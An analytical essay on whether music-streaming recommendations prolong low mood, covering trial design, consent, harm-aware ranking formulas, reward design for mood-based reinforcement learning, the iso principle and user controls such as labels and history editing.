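People also tire of long studies. The Vienna students answered 80% of the scheduled questions in the first five days and 40% in the last five. On 64% of the days when they reported stressful events in the evening, they had logged none of those events at the time.

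Missing answers bias the results most when they depend on how the songs made people feel. Suppose 100 people hear more ballads, and 20 of them end the evening with a mood rating of 2 while the others end it with a 4. The true average is 3.6. If those 20 feel too low to answer, the service will measure an average of 4 and may conclude that the ballads did no harm. It should check whether response rates differ between the continuations. Stray and colleagues did this for their rankings and found no significant differences. Equal rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because different kinds of people could be dropping out of each group.

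Asking users how they feel can also change how they listen. Some of the students McFerran and colleagues interviewed said the questions made them think more about why they were playing music, and one began trying more uplifting songs. A nightly question about feelings could also lead someone prone to rumination to brood.

The service could test whether asking listeners about their mood changes what they play by never asking a randomly chosen group and comparing what that group plays with what everyone else plays. This would not show directly whether the questions change mood, because the service would have no mood ratings from the people it never asks.

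### Relief tonight and harm next month

Asking users how they feel after half an hour could lead a platform to choose the wrong content to show next, because content that brings relief that evening may not improve their mood over a month. In *Smartphone-Based Psychotherapeutic Micro-Interventions to Improve Mood in a Real-World Setting*, people felt better after short exercises on their phones than before them, but their mood did not improve over the 13-day programme.

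Following up a few days later is of limited help. By then the listener has had other sad sessions, each with its own random continuation, so the trial measures only how one evening of ballads affects her mood three days later. That effect is probably very small, even if thirty such evenings would do real damage.

To study the thirty evenings, the service has to randomize people as well as sessions. For six weeks, it could recommend similar music to some listeners after 80% of their sad sessions and to others after 20%, and ask everyone about their well-being each week. Detecting an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook would take more than 4,000 people in each group. That would be a large sample for a university study, but a large streaming service has far more listeners than that.

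The service also has to decide whether its recommender should learn from plays during the trial. If ballads assigned on Monday count as ordinary plays, they change Tuesday's recommendations, and the continuations are no longer cleanly separate. If the recommender ignores them, the trial tests the songs but leaves out the feedback from plays to recommendations. Ignoring them makes sense when comparing single sessions. Over six weeks, though, that feedback is a large part of what the service wants to know about, so the recommender should learn from each listener's plays as usual.

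### Consent and the risk of harm

A trial like this may give sad people music that makes them sadder. Platforms have a poor record with such experiments. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a study of emotional contagion in which Meta altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without asking them individually beforehand. The paper also mentions an unauthorized experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView that used undisclosed AI-generated comments.

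A service that tests whether its recommendations worsen mood already suspects that one of the options may hurt people, which is a good reason to let them decide whether to take part. The usual defence of running such a trial without consent is that platforms constantly change their rankings without asking permission. This has some merit, because if the service already plays more sad songs after a sad session, the trial need not give anyone more of them than before, and refusing to run it leaves everyone with the untested version.

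A music service could ask users to consent to an experiment without telling them which songs they will get, and promise them full details at the end. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky that took a similar approach. Participants knew they were in a study and that their feed might seem different.

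Requiring consent makes the sample smaller and less typical. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for a study by Stray and colleagues, but only 3.7% of those who completed it ended up in the study, although many of the others were ineligible. A service that asks its own users inside the app would probably recruit a larger share, but people in a very low mood may be the least likely to sign up.

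A first trial could compare the present queue with a gentler one, so that no sad songs need to be added. One experiment on X removed hostile posts and a second added them, but the removal alone was enough to reveal the link with sadness. A gentler queue still carries some risk, because it could take away ballads that console the listener.

The hardest choice is whether to include the people most at risk. McFerran and colleagues excluded students in treatment for serious mental health problems, as studies in this area commonly do. This protects those students from the trial, but they keep using the ordinary service, and nobody learns how it affects them. Including them would be easier to justify if the service only reduced their share of sad songs, checked mood ratings as they came in, and stopped any continuation that was clearly lowering mood. These checks would catch a sharp drop within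 days, but harm that builds over weeks could be well advanced before the ratings showed it.

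## Ranking objectives that would avoid prolonging low mood

If a trial showed that a service's recommendations prolonged low moods, the service could change how it ranks songs to weaken the mood loop. It could lower *k*, so that a low mood brings less sad music, or lower *b*, by keeping the sad songs that console a listener and dropping the ones that make her brood. Lowering *b* would be better because she would keep the songs that help her, but the service would need to know which songs those are, and most published proposals assume that somebody already knows this.

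### Penalizing risky items

The simplest option leaves the main recommender alone and re-ranks its output. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a rule of this kind, called RankAid, for people at risk of suicide. An ordinary model first predicts how relevant each item is to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. RankAid then adjusts the prediction:

score = max(0, relevance − α·v·ρ + β·v·τ)

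- *v* is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis).
- *ρ* is the item's risk, from 0 to 1.
- *τ* is the item's therapeutic value, from 0 to 1, meaning its potential to calm or comfort.
- *α* and *β* set the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

When *v* is 0, both adjustments disappear and the user gets the ordinary ranking.

Suppose a harmful item has a predicted relevance of 0.8 and a therapeutic one 0.6. The *ρ* and *τ* values below are roughly the averages for such items in the researchers' data, and *α* and *β* are both 0.2, as in their main test.

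| Item | Relevance | *ρ* | *τ* | Score at *v* = 0.5 | Score at *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Therapeutic | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The harmful item scores 0.8 − 0.122*v* and the therapeutic one scores 0.6 + 0.1*v*, so the harmful item ranks higher until *v* exceeds 0.2 / 0.222, or about 0.90. That is close to the most extreme crisis the scale allows. Raising both weights to 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.36, but would also override more of what users like.

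The researchers tested RankAid on a public collection of film ratings. They used a language model to score each film's risk and therapeutic value from its title, genres and synopsis, and to label it harmful, therapeutic or neutral. *Toy Story*, for example, got 0.05 for risk and 0.85 for therapeutic value. They then raised *v* step by step for every simulated user and looked at the top ten recommendations.

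| Vulnerability (*v*) | Harmful films | Films with high therapeutic value | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well the order of the recommendations matches the users' own ratings, with the most weight on the top places. Harmful films no longer appeared in the recommendations once *v* reached 0.56, well below the 0.90 in the example. This is probably because almost half of the 3,882 films counted as therapeutic, so there were usually ten therapeutic films with predictions close to those of the harmful ones.

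Accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a loss of almost a third, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues describe it as slight. The disappearance of harmful films is also less impressive than it seems, because the same language model supplied both the risk scores that the formula penalizes and the labels that define a harmful film. The simulation shows that the formula works mathematically, but not that it would make anyone feel better, since the researchers set *v* themselves and measured no one's mood.

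A music service would have to get *v* from an error-prone detector. If it used the 28% chance from the earlier example as a flagged listener's *v*, the harmful item's lead would shrink only from 0.20 to 0.14.

The formula has a deeper problem with sad songs, because an item's risk *ρ* and therapeutic value *τ* are the same for every listener. The language model is instructed to count hopelessness towards a film's risk and "deep emotional validation" towards its therapeutic value. A breakup ballad could easily have both. When *α* and *β* are equal, the adjustment is *α·v·*(*τ* − *ρ*), which is zero for a ballad that scores 0.7 on each, whether it consoles the listener or keeps them brooding.

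A cautious platform might set *α* higher than *β*, which would make the ballad rank lower for both listeners. But for a listener whom the extra sad songs console, removing all of them would double the share of a low mood left after one step, from 30% to 60%, under the invented figures for the loop equation.

Adding variety to the recommendations is a gentler alternative that needs no detector. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues argue that variety is not enough in a crisis, because a varied list can still include content about self-harm and users often see irrelevant variety as noise. The first objection is strong for suicidal users but much weaker for the break-up listener, since a few sad songs among twenty are unlikely to endanger her. Modest variety would also help the service find out what else she would like.

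### When recommendations change tastes

RankAid adjusts each ranking without accounting for how the ranking will affect what the user wants later. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a penalty on harm can become useless if the recommender ignores such effects.

In their model, the platform never recommends anything harmful. The user either accepts a recommendation or goes off and finds something herself, and what she finds may be harmful. The platform tries to maximize:

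objective = P(accept) − λ·P(harm)

P(harm) = (1 − P(accept))·h

Here *h* is the chance that something she finds herself is harmful, and *λ* is how heavily the platform weighs harm against accepted recommendations. Putting the second line into the first gives:

objective = (1 + λh)·P(accept) − λh

If her tastes are fixed, *h* is a constant. The objective then rises whenever P(accept) rises, however large *λ*, the weight on harm, is. The best policy is therefore to recommend whatever she is most likely to accept, just as it would be if the platform optimized only for clicks.

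The result is different when a user's tastes can change. Chee and colleagues assume that everything a user consumes shifts her tastes towards it, while her long-standing preferences pull them back. Under this assumption, the platform's recommendations affect *h*.

Suppose "harm" for the break-up listener means that she puts on one of a few songs she knows will make her brood. The service never plays these songs itself, but it can recommend either other ballads or warm, quiet songs. The numbers are invented, and *λ* = 2.

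| Assumption | Recommendations | P(accept) | *h* | P(harm) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes stay fixed | Ballads | 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.72 |
| Tastes stay fixed | Warm songs | 70% | 20% | 6% | 0.58 |
| Tastes shift | Ballads | 80% | 50% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Tastes shift | Warm songs | 70% | 10% | 3% | 0.64 |

If her tastes are fixed, the ballads are better on both counts, because they keep her from looking for the worse songs. If weeks of ballads make her want the worse songs more, the warm songs are better. A service that assumed fixed tastes would still choose the ballads, and its designers would believe they had accounted for harm.

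The platform could try to fix this by alternating between working out where tastes will settle under its current recommendations and picking the best recommendations for those tastes. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Each time the platform picks recommendations, it treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty again has no effect on its choice.

Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the tastes users eventually settle into, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly. They tested it in a simulation based on real film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if it had the worst rating in a parents' guide for something such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, the chance of a harmful choice was 3.7% with their method and 5.4% with a recommender that assumed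 fixed tastes. Users also accepted more of their method's recommendations (81.2% against 74.9%). Their method did better on both measures in all five genres. For fantasy films, however, the alternating method did almost exactly as well as the new one, so the failure they prove is possible does not always happen.

RankAid's penalty still has an effect despite their proof, because the harmful items are among the candidates for recommendation and penalizing them changes the ranking however tastes change. But if a service removed the songs labelled harmful and filled the gaps with the most similar songs left, the listener's tastes might drift towards the removed songs, which she could find with one search.

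Planning around tastes here relies on the assumption that recommending something draws people's tastes toward it, which may be wrong for music. If people tire of ballads, playing more of them would push their tastes away. The main simulation also gave harmful films half as much pull on tastes as other films. When the researchers made that pull relatively stronger, the advantage of planning shrank, and sad songs could plausibly pull hard on someone who is already sad. The method also optimizes for where tastes eventually settle, which could take longer than the month in which the break-up listener needs help. The model covers changes in taste but not changes in mood.

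Chee and colleagues cite researchers who raise an ethical objection too, arguing that recommendations that shift users' preferences may amount to manipulation. But a service affects users' preferences even if it ignores that effect when choosing recommendations, so ignoring it doesn't avoid the objection.

### Rewarding recovery

A platform could use reinforcement learning to train its recommender to improve mood, instead of correcting a score that predicts engagement. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. But it learns to raise the reward by any available means, including ones its designers did not intend.

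*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* proposes such a system for short videos. An ordinary engagement model picks the videos while the user's mood is stable. After three or more days of mainly negative or neutral mood, a reinforcement learning agent takes over. Its reward has three parts, the last two with adjustable weights:

reward = engagement + w₁ × recovery bonus + w₂ × improvement in causes of mood

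The recovery bonus is 1 when the user's mood goes from negative to neutral or positive, and 0 otherwise. The last part rewards changes in factors that an algorithm has identified as causes of the next day's mood, such as time spent watching.

In the simulation, the full system reduced the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14 and reduced the engagement reward by only 2.25%. A second test, which switched off parts of the reward, is much less encouraging. Without the emotion part, negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and users recovered slightly faster, in 7.74 days instead of 7.82. Switching off the engagement part left negative days, recovery time and engagement unchanged. The full system also had 2.14 negative days in the first test but 14.98 in the second, so the first result deserves little weight.

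The recovery bonus is easy to exploit because it rewards recovering, not staying well. The agent gets no bonus for a user who feels fine all month, but five for a user whose mood drops and recovers five times. The agent takes over only after a bad stretch, which limits the opportunity for this, but the bonus doesn't penalize it for letting mood fall again.

A better reward would count drops as well as rises. If *m*₀ is the user's mood at the start and *m*₃ her mood three days later, the daily changes add up to:

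(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) = m₃ − m₀

Every drop cancels a later rise of the same size, so making someone miserable and then cheering her up earns nothing.

This fix works only if the system measures users' actual moods, and this system's mood labels are only patterns of behaviour. An agent can make users "happier" by getting them to watch and interact more, while the break-up listener might be labelled "disappointed" if she put her phone down and went to bed early. The system's mood predictor was right 98.3% of the time at predicting these labels, which doesn't show that it could tell how users felt.

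### Asking people how they feel

A service could instead ask users to rate their mood and reward the recommender when the ratings rise. The most obvious way to raise them is to play cheerful songs, which some sad listeners would resent.

Suppose the service plays a cheerful queue to 100 sad listeners and asks them to rate their mood out of 7. Sixty keep listening and answer 5. The other 40 get irritated and switch off without answering, and their mood is 3. The service records an average of 5, although the true average is 4.2. If 100 similar listeners hear ballads and all report a mood of 4.4, the cheerful queue looks 0.6 points better even though it is 0.2 points worse.

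Missing answers are a bigger problem in a training reward than in a trial. A trial compares a few options that people chose in advance, while a recommender trained on the ratings searches millions of songs for whatever raises the average. It can raise the average by playing songs that drive away the people who would have given low ratings. The service could count a missing answer as a poor one, but then the recommender would score better by keeping people in the app until the question appeared, so it would again be rewarded for engagement.

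If users rate content too soon, even honest ratings may favor content that brings only short-lived relief. In a four-week experiment by Garrido's team, neither the happy nor the sad playlist had a lasting effect on mood (*Musical prescriptions for mood improvement*, 2016).

Waiting longer to measure a listener's mood makes it harder to tell which songs affected it. Over a month of twenty songs an evening, the break-up listener hears 600 songs, and her mood at the end also reflects her job, her sleep and her former partner. Reinforcement learning systems usually make training easier by discounting later rewards, but this also favours songs that bring relief tonight over songs that help her recover next month. The system for short videos, for example, multiplies a reward by 0.95 for every day of delay, so an improvement 30 days away counts for about 21% as much as the same improvement today.

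### Satisfaction, complaints and body signals

Instead of ranking by engagement or mood, a platform could rank by how much users say they like its recommendations. In the thesis *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026), users rated recommendations based on similarity to other music, and recommendations that also favoured the mood they had reported. They rated the mood-matched ones higher on average. A recommender trained on such ratings could therefore learn to recommend sad songs to sad users. That would suit listeners who find sad songs consoling, but a song's rating can't show whether it left the listener brooding for hours afterwards.

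It would probably be better to ask the user the next morning whether she was glad she had spent the evening listening. An evening of crying over an old album could then count in favour of the recommendations, while one that dragged on against her better judgement would count against them. Her answers would still be biased, because someone who wakes up low may regret the previous evening whatever she heard.

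Complaints are another possible signal. According to Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues, social networks already limit what the industry calls negative user experiences, typically by moving the content responsible down the feed after the main model has ranked it. This can catch content that people dislike, but it would do little about a mood loop built on songs the listener loves, since she has no reason to complain about them. A platform could also reduce complaints by making them harder to submit.

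A service could measure body signals instead of asking listeners how they feel. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaBeats, an app used with a headset that measures brain activity. The music becomes clearer when the listener's alpha waves, which researchers associate with relaxed wakefulness, are relatively strong. In one study, 50 people took part in 15 sessions of this training or of a comparison. Alpha activity rose by 10% in the group that trained it, and people in this group were more than twice as likely to call the training relaxing. But their scores for stress and relaxation did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but it shows why a service should not assume that improving a signal will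 improve the feeling it stands for.

All of these signals are safer for checking a recommender than for training it. A service could keep its usual objective, test a few ranking rules in randomized trials, and reject any rule that lowered people's mood the next day or over six weeks. The recommender would never receive the mood ratings, so it could not learn which songs inflate them. A rule that passed could still harm a minority of listeners.

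### Matching first, then shifting

Music therapists try to avoid unwelcome cheerfulness by using the *iso principle*, which dates from the 1940s. A patient first hears music that matches their present mood, and the music then moves gradually towards the mood they want. In the 1950s, therapists mainly applied the idea to tempo, but since the 1970s they have emphasised emotion.

Starcke, Mayr and von Georgi (2021), in *Emotion Modulation through Music after Sadness Induction*, tested the principle online with 107 healthy adults. Everyone watched a three-minute film scene in which a boy tries to wake his father, a boxer who has just died. They then heard two pieces of classical music, each about 90 seconds long, in one of four randomly assigned sequences: sad then happy, happy then sad, both sad, or both happy.

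The group that heard sad then happy music ended in the best mood. On a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant, it finished 1.11 points above the group that heard two sad pieces and 1.29 points above the group that heard happy then sad music. But both of those groups had just heard a sad piece, so the differences may show only that people feel better right after a happy one.

The key test of the iso principle compares sad-then-happy music with two happy pieces, because it shows whether starting with sad music adds anything. The sad-then-happy group also scored higher in this comparison, but not significantly. With about 27 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of half a point. Negative emotions fell overall, with no significant difference between the four sequences. Without a group that heard no music, the experiment couldn't show how much the sadness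 would have faded by itself.

Starcke and colleagues also report that the principle worked for women but not for men. Only 38 men took part, spread over four groups, which is too few to establish a difference between the sexes.

Venkatesan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a sad piece followed by a happy one relieves sadness better than two happy ones. This overstates a result that was not significant. (Venkatesan works for Universal Music Group, which has a commercial interest in therapeutic uses of music.) Elsewhere in the review, they write more carefully that nobody has yet isolated the effect of the sequence. Doing so would require comparing a sequence meant to improve mood with the same kind of music in another order, such as the reverse.

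Some apps already use this principle. Spiritune asks users how they feel and how they want to feel, then picks music to lead from one to the other. LUCID lets users mark their mood on a chart of valence and arousal or take a photo of their face. *The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety* describes how LUCID's software predicts the best order of tracks for reaching a calmer state, using reinforcement learning trained on listeners' emotional responses. The paper's trial compared music combined with rhythmic beats, music alone, beats alone and pink noise in 163 people taking medication for anxiety, so it tested the beats and not the order of the tracks.

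Large streaming services do not seem to choose songs by predicting how a listener's mood will develop, and Xu knows of no deployed music service that does.

Newer research addresses some of the gaps. *Personalised affect-regulation playlists* (2026) is a test in the general population, with plans registered in advance. *Music listening according to the iso principle in patients with mood disorders* (2026) studies patients, whom Starcke and colleagues excluded. A registered trial, *An ISO Principle-Based Music Intervention for Reducing Stress, Anxiety, and Depression* (2025), compares personalized playlists with a control group. In each case, the strongest evidence for the iso principle would be a gradual sequence working better than music that expresses the desired mood from the start.

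### A gradual shift as a ranking rule

A recommender could apply the iso principle by giving each place in the queue a target valence and penalizing songs that are far from it:

score = relevance − γ × |song's valence − target valence|

Suppose the break-up listener's own choices have an average valence of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The service raises its target from there to 0.6 over twenty songs, or by 0.02 per song. The penalty strength *γ* is 1. A typical ballad has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of 0.2, and a typical warm song has a relevance of 0.7 and a valence of 0.4.

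| Place in queue | Target valence | Ballad's score | Warm song's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The ballads fill the first seven places, and the warm songs follow from the eighth. This rule has two advantages over RankAid. It uses only how sad the listener's recent choices have been, so the system does not have to judge whether her mood is harmful. It also does little damage when it is wrong, because a listener who simply loves sad songwriters gets some slightly warmer songs that she would probably have liked anyway.

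A rule that matches a listener's sad mood before gradually shifting away from sad songs fails if she stops early. If she goes to bed after six songs, she has heard only ballads, just as she would have under ordinary matching. The service could avoid this by starting the shift as soon as autoplay takes over. By then she has usually chosen several sad songs herself, and these serve as the matching part of the sequence.

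It is harder to decide what the service should do if she skips the first warm song. It could go back to ballads or carry on with the plan. Going back respects her choice, but it may give the least help to people who ruminate. In the eight-minute experiment that Kinghorn describes, they were the ones who did not move on to joyful songs by themselves. Carrying on might annoy her until she leaves, and then the service can't influence what she hears next. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the same target after a skip, try a different song at that level, and give up after a second skip.

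The service also has to choose a target mood. The therapy apps ask users, but a service that relies on autoplay has to infer it, and happiness is probably the wrong target. The depressed students in Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues' experiment generally preferred calm music to both sad and happy music. Raising valence while keeping arousal low would suit those preferences better than moving towards upbeat pop. Changes between songs would also be less noticeable, since the tempo and volume could stay almost the same.

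## Who decides that a mood is harmful

A service that steers a listener away from ballads has judged that she would be better off with something else. If it does this without telling her, she can't agree or object. It could instead explain the change, ask her first, or give her controls to make the change herself.

### The case for acting silently

The argument for silent intervention has three premises:

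1. The service already shapes what people hear.
2. Its recommendations harm some of them.
3. Those people may not notice the harm.

The conclusion is that the service should quietly play those people something better.

A recommender that queues ballads because the break-up listener finishes them is at least following her choices, while one that holds them back for her own good is overruling her. This difference remains even though the service always shapes what people hear, since autoplay has to play something and no choice of song is neutral. A defender of holding songs back can reply that ranking by engagement also overrules people when it feeds an impulse they later regret. That is a fair point, but it applies only to the evenings she regrets.

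The claim that recommendations harm some listeners is plausible, but nobody has shown it for music. Even a trial that showed such harm would not identify which listeners to protect.

Ifländer and colleagues give the most developed account of whether people notice affective harm. They define it as an effect that sets back someone's psychological well-being or emotional autonomy, among other things, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". They worry most about what they call affective self-alienation, in which long exposure to a system changes what a person feels and therefore what she notices. She may stop caring about something without being able to tell, because her new feelings seem as much her own as the old ones did.

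This could happen, but it is dangerous for a platform to assume. If the listener says she is fine and the platform treats her answer as a sign of how far the harm has gone, nothing she says can prove the platform wrong. Many people also seem to notice the harm, including the ruminators in Garrido and Schubert's experiment and some of the adolescents McFerran and Saarikallio interviewed.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that silence works better than openness. This is partly plausible, because telling the listener that she seems depressed would be alarming and often wrong, and asking about her feelings every night could start her brooding. But secrecy has no obvious advantage over announcing a policy without commenting on anybody. The service's settings menu could explain that autoplay moves gradually away from sad songs after a run of them, and offer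 a switch to turn this off.

So the argument supports a better default for everyone more than it supports singling out particular listeners. Flagging a listener requires a judgement about that person, whereas gentler autoplay only requires one about how songs affect people on average. Acting on an individual without asking is much easier to defend when the danger is suicide, because wrongly failing to act can't be undone, but few evenings of break-up songs carry a risk that serious.

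### Objections and replies

Sadness is often the right response to a loss. If the listener felt fine a week after a five-year relationship ended, she might wonder how much it had meant to her. Going over what happened can also help her understand it. A service that treated each low evening as a problem to fix would interfere with this on the basis of her listening history alone.

A defender could reply that sadness alone is not a harmful mood, so the service would act only when a mood lasts or deepens. This answers the objection in principle but not in practice, because the log can't show whether a listener is just sad or her mood is lasting or deepening. A better reply is that changing autoplay doesn't stop anyone from grieving, since a listener can still play any ballad she likes. The objection is much stronger against a service that ranks sad songs lower in her search results or rearranges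 her own playlists.

False alarms are a separate problem, because they take consoling music away from people who were doing well with it. In the earlier example, only 28% of the listeners that a detector flagged were in a harmful mood. Suppose an intervention brings a benefit *B* to each of them and imposes a cost *C* on each of the others. It does more good than harm only if:

0.28 × B > 0.72 × C

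The benefit has to be at least 2.6 times the harm. The real threshold is higher, because sad songs also console some people in a harmful mood.

One response is to make the intervention mild. This reduces both its benefit and its harm, so it helps only if the harm falls faster. With autoplay the harm probably does fall faster, because a listener who wants her ballads back can find them with one search, while someone who would have let the queue run for two hours hears something different the whole time.

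Ifländer and colleagues argue that a system that misreads a person's feelings denies her experience, which is itself a harm that this sum leaves out. That seems right about a chatbot that tells a grieving person she is angry, but it is less convincing about a queue of songs, which contains no statement about the listener that she could recognise as false.

The objection about data is harder to answer. A record of when someone feels low is useful to anyone who wants to sell them something at those times. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook described to an advertiser how it could work out when teenagers felt anxious or useless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. Even if that is true, the analysis existed and somebody had thought an advertiser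 would want to hear about it.

A music service could limit this risk by estimating mood on the user's phone and deleting the estimate within the hour. It could also avoid estimating mood at all, since a gradual shift needs only the valence of the last few songs. These are good precautions, but anyone who has the listening log can still estimate her mood from it later. Deleting old plays would protect her more than promising not to analyse them. A stored mood score still adds to the danger, because it spares others the work of estimating her mood and looks more reliable than it is.

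### Four standards for "harmful"

Whoever decides also needs a standard. The break-up listener is a useful test, because a good standard should distinguish between the songs consoling her and the songs keeping her brooding.

| Standard | If the songs console her | If they keep her brooding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present wish | Not harmful | Not harmful | She can want what hurts her |
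| Her later judgement | Not harmful | Probably harmful | It comes late and depends on when she gives it |
| A symptom scale | Possibly harmful at first | Harmful | It ignores what she is sad about |
| A clinician's view | Probably not harmful | Harmful if severe enough | Nobody can interview millions of users |

*Her present wish.* Tonight she wants ballads in both stories, so this standard doesn't distinguish them. It is more useful if the service asks how she wants to feel instead of what she wants to hear. The depressed people in the experiments on music choice mostly said they wanted to feel happy and calm, regardless of what they then chose to play. If she wants to feel calmer and the songs leave her more agitated each night, her own standard is enough to judge that they are failing.

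*Her later judgement.* Six months later, she could say whether she was glad of those evenings. This fits the common-sense idea that people are the best judges of their own lives once they have some distance. But her answer depends on when she is asked. In the second week she may regret the songs because she regrets everything, and after a year she may value a month that was miserable to live through. If she has recovered, she may also credit the songs with improvement that came from the passage of time. And if recommendations can reshape what people feel, as Ifländer and colleagues fear, her later approval could be one of their effects.

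*A symptom scale.* Someone who answers "some of the time" to all ten questions on the K10, the distress scale used in the Last.fm studies, scores 30, which is high enough for those studies' at-risk group. Those answers would be unremarkable after a painful break-up, so the scale could flag her in both stories. Repeating it would help, since her score should fall if she is recovering. But two people with the same symptoms would get the same score, even if one's sadness fit her situation and the other's had no obvious cause.

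A clinician can ask about all of this in an interview, along with sleep, work and thoughts of suicide. But clinicians mainly decide whether someone has a disorder, and the brooding listener may not have one. Some of their cutoffs are also conventions. For adults, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder six months after a death, while the American Psychiatric Association's requires twelve. Neither manual sets such a period for a break-up.

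None of these standards works for every decision. To choose between two autoplay rules, a service could reasonably combine the later judgements of thousands of users with a symptom scale, because errors that matter for one person partly cancel out in a comparison between randomized groups. These measures would not justify refusing to play a song that a user has asked for. Her present wish should decide, except perhaps in an emergency.

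### Labels

One way to leave the choice with users is to tell them what to expect. Kelly and Sharot tested this with web pages in their fourth study.

In one study, 109 people saw three pages of Google search results, one at a time. Each page had three real results for the same search: one with very positive text, one with very negative text and one in between. Participants picked a result and read it for 90 seconds. For 55 of them, each result had a small scale beside it, from "feel better" to "feel worse", with an arrow marking where that webpage fell. The other 54 saw no labels.

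People who saw labels chose fewer negative pages (p = 0.043). They also chose more positive ones, but this difference just missed significance (p = 0.052). The labels accounted for about 4% of the variation in how many negative pages people chose, so the effect was modest and could easily fail to replicate.

To see whether the labels improved mood, Kelly and Sharot recruited another 200 people, who each made six choices and rated their mood after every page. They chose positive pages 48% of the time, neutral ones 28% and negative ones 24%, and they felt better after more positive pages. Kelly and Sharot conclude that the labels led people to browse in a way that improved their mood, but all 200 people saw labels, so there was no comparison group. People felt better after pages labelled "feel better", but that might have been just as true without the labels. Telling people that a page will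 cheer them up may also affect the rating they give a minute and a half later.

The labels also had a weaker basis than they seemed to. They were supposed to show how a page makes people feel on average, but the researchers had sorted the pages by the share of positive and negative words in the text. That is a reasonable shortcut for web pages, but it would work poorly for songs, because the emotional words in a song's lyrics had almost no relation to whether the song helped people.

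Kelly and Sharot themselves advise against labelling content by emotion alone, because someone looking up smoking and cancer may need to read something upsetting. Their browser tool also scores how useful each page is for taking action and how much it adds to the reader's knowledge. Songs have no close equivalent. The nearest might be a note about what a song is good for, but that differs from one listener to the next.

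A music service could instead base its labels on the user's own ratings, such as "you usually feel worse after this album". This would need a lot of data. If her ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, then comparing ten evenings with the album and ten without gives a standard error of 1.1 × √(2/10), or about 0.5 points. Differences of up to a point could easily be chance. If she plays the album on her worst evenings, her ratings would also be lower after it even if it had no effect on her mood.

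### Asking for a mood

A mood selector such as Deezer's lets users say whether they want sad music or calm music. A recommender can't tell this from the fact that a user finished a ballad. Many sad people might pick calm music, as the depressed students did when offered both.

*Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, the thesis in which users preferred mood-matched recommendations, shows how little research there is on whether such input helps. Its software places the user's mood and each candidate song on the scales of valence and energy, then picks songs at random with these weights:

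weight = exp(−distance / k)

The *distance* is between the song and the mood, and *k* sets how closely they must match. Users rated one song chosen this way and one chosen only for its similarity to music they already played, without knowing which was which.

*Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* reports an average rating of 3.59 out of 5 for the mood-matched songs and 2.67 for the others (p ≈ 0.010). The averages were 4.00 and 2.00 for people who entered "sad", and 5.00 and 2.33 for those who entered "relaxed". Mood matching made no difference for people who entered "distressed".

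Only six people took part, giving 27 ratings of each system. The test behind the p-value assumes 27 independent opinions, which overstates the evidence. The averages for the nine moods are consistent with three ratings per mood, so the result for "sad" means very little. The matching may also have been loose. The thesis illustrates the formula with *k* = 5, at which a song at the opposite corner of the chart from the user's mood would still be 75% as likely to be picked as a song that matched it perfectly. If the experiment used a similar value, something other than mood probably explains much of the difference.

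More importantly, the participants rated the quality of the recommendations, and nobody measured how they felt afterwards.

The thesis also treats the mood a user enters as both how they feel and how they want to feel. These are the same for someone who is relaxed and wants to stay that way, but not for someone in distress. A better mood selector would ask for both, as some of the therapy apps do. But people who don't open it, such as the listener who lets autoplay run until she falls asleep, would still not have said how they want to feel.

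### Editing the history

Other controls change what the recommender learns. Spotify lets users exclude a playlist from their taste profile, and its private sessions may also keep an evening's listening from affecting recommendations. TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations.

In the earlier example, where the service set each evening's mix by which songs the listener had finished, the share of sad songs rose from 50% to 88% in a week. If she had excluded four of the seven evenings, it would have reached only 70%. Excluding an evening doesn't change what she hears that night, so it doesn't help someone whose own choices are the problem. But it keeps a bad week from affecting the next week's recommendations, and nobody has to judge whether the week was harmful.

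A full reset also discards years of favourites, so it would make more sense to let people erase a period, such as the month after a break-up. They would have to know that the period was affecting their recommendations, though, and the participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops found such connections hard to see. A service could help by showing how the mix has changed, with a message such as "70% of your recent recommendations were slow and sad, up from 30% in spring." This describes the songs, so it can be accurate even when the service can't detect the listener's mood.

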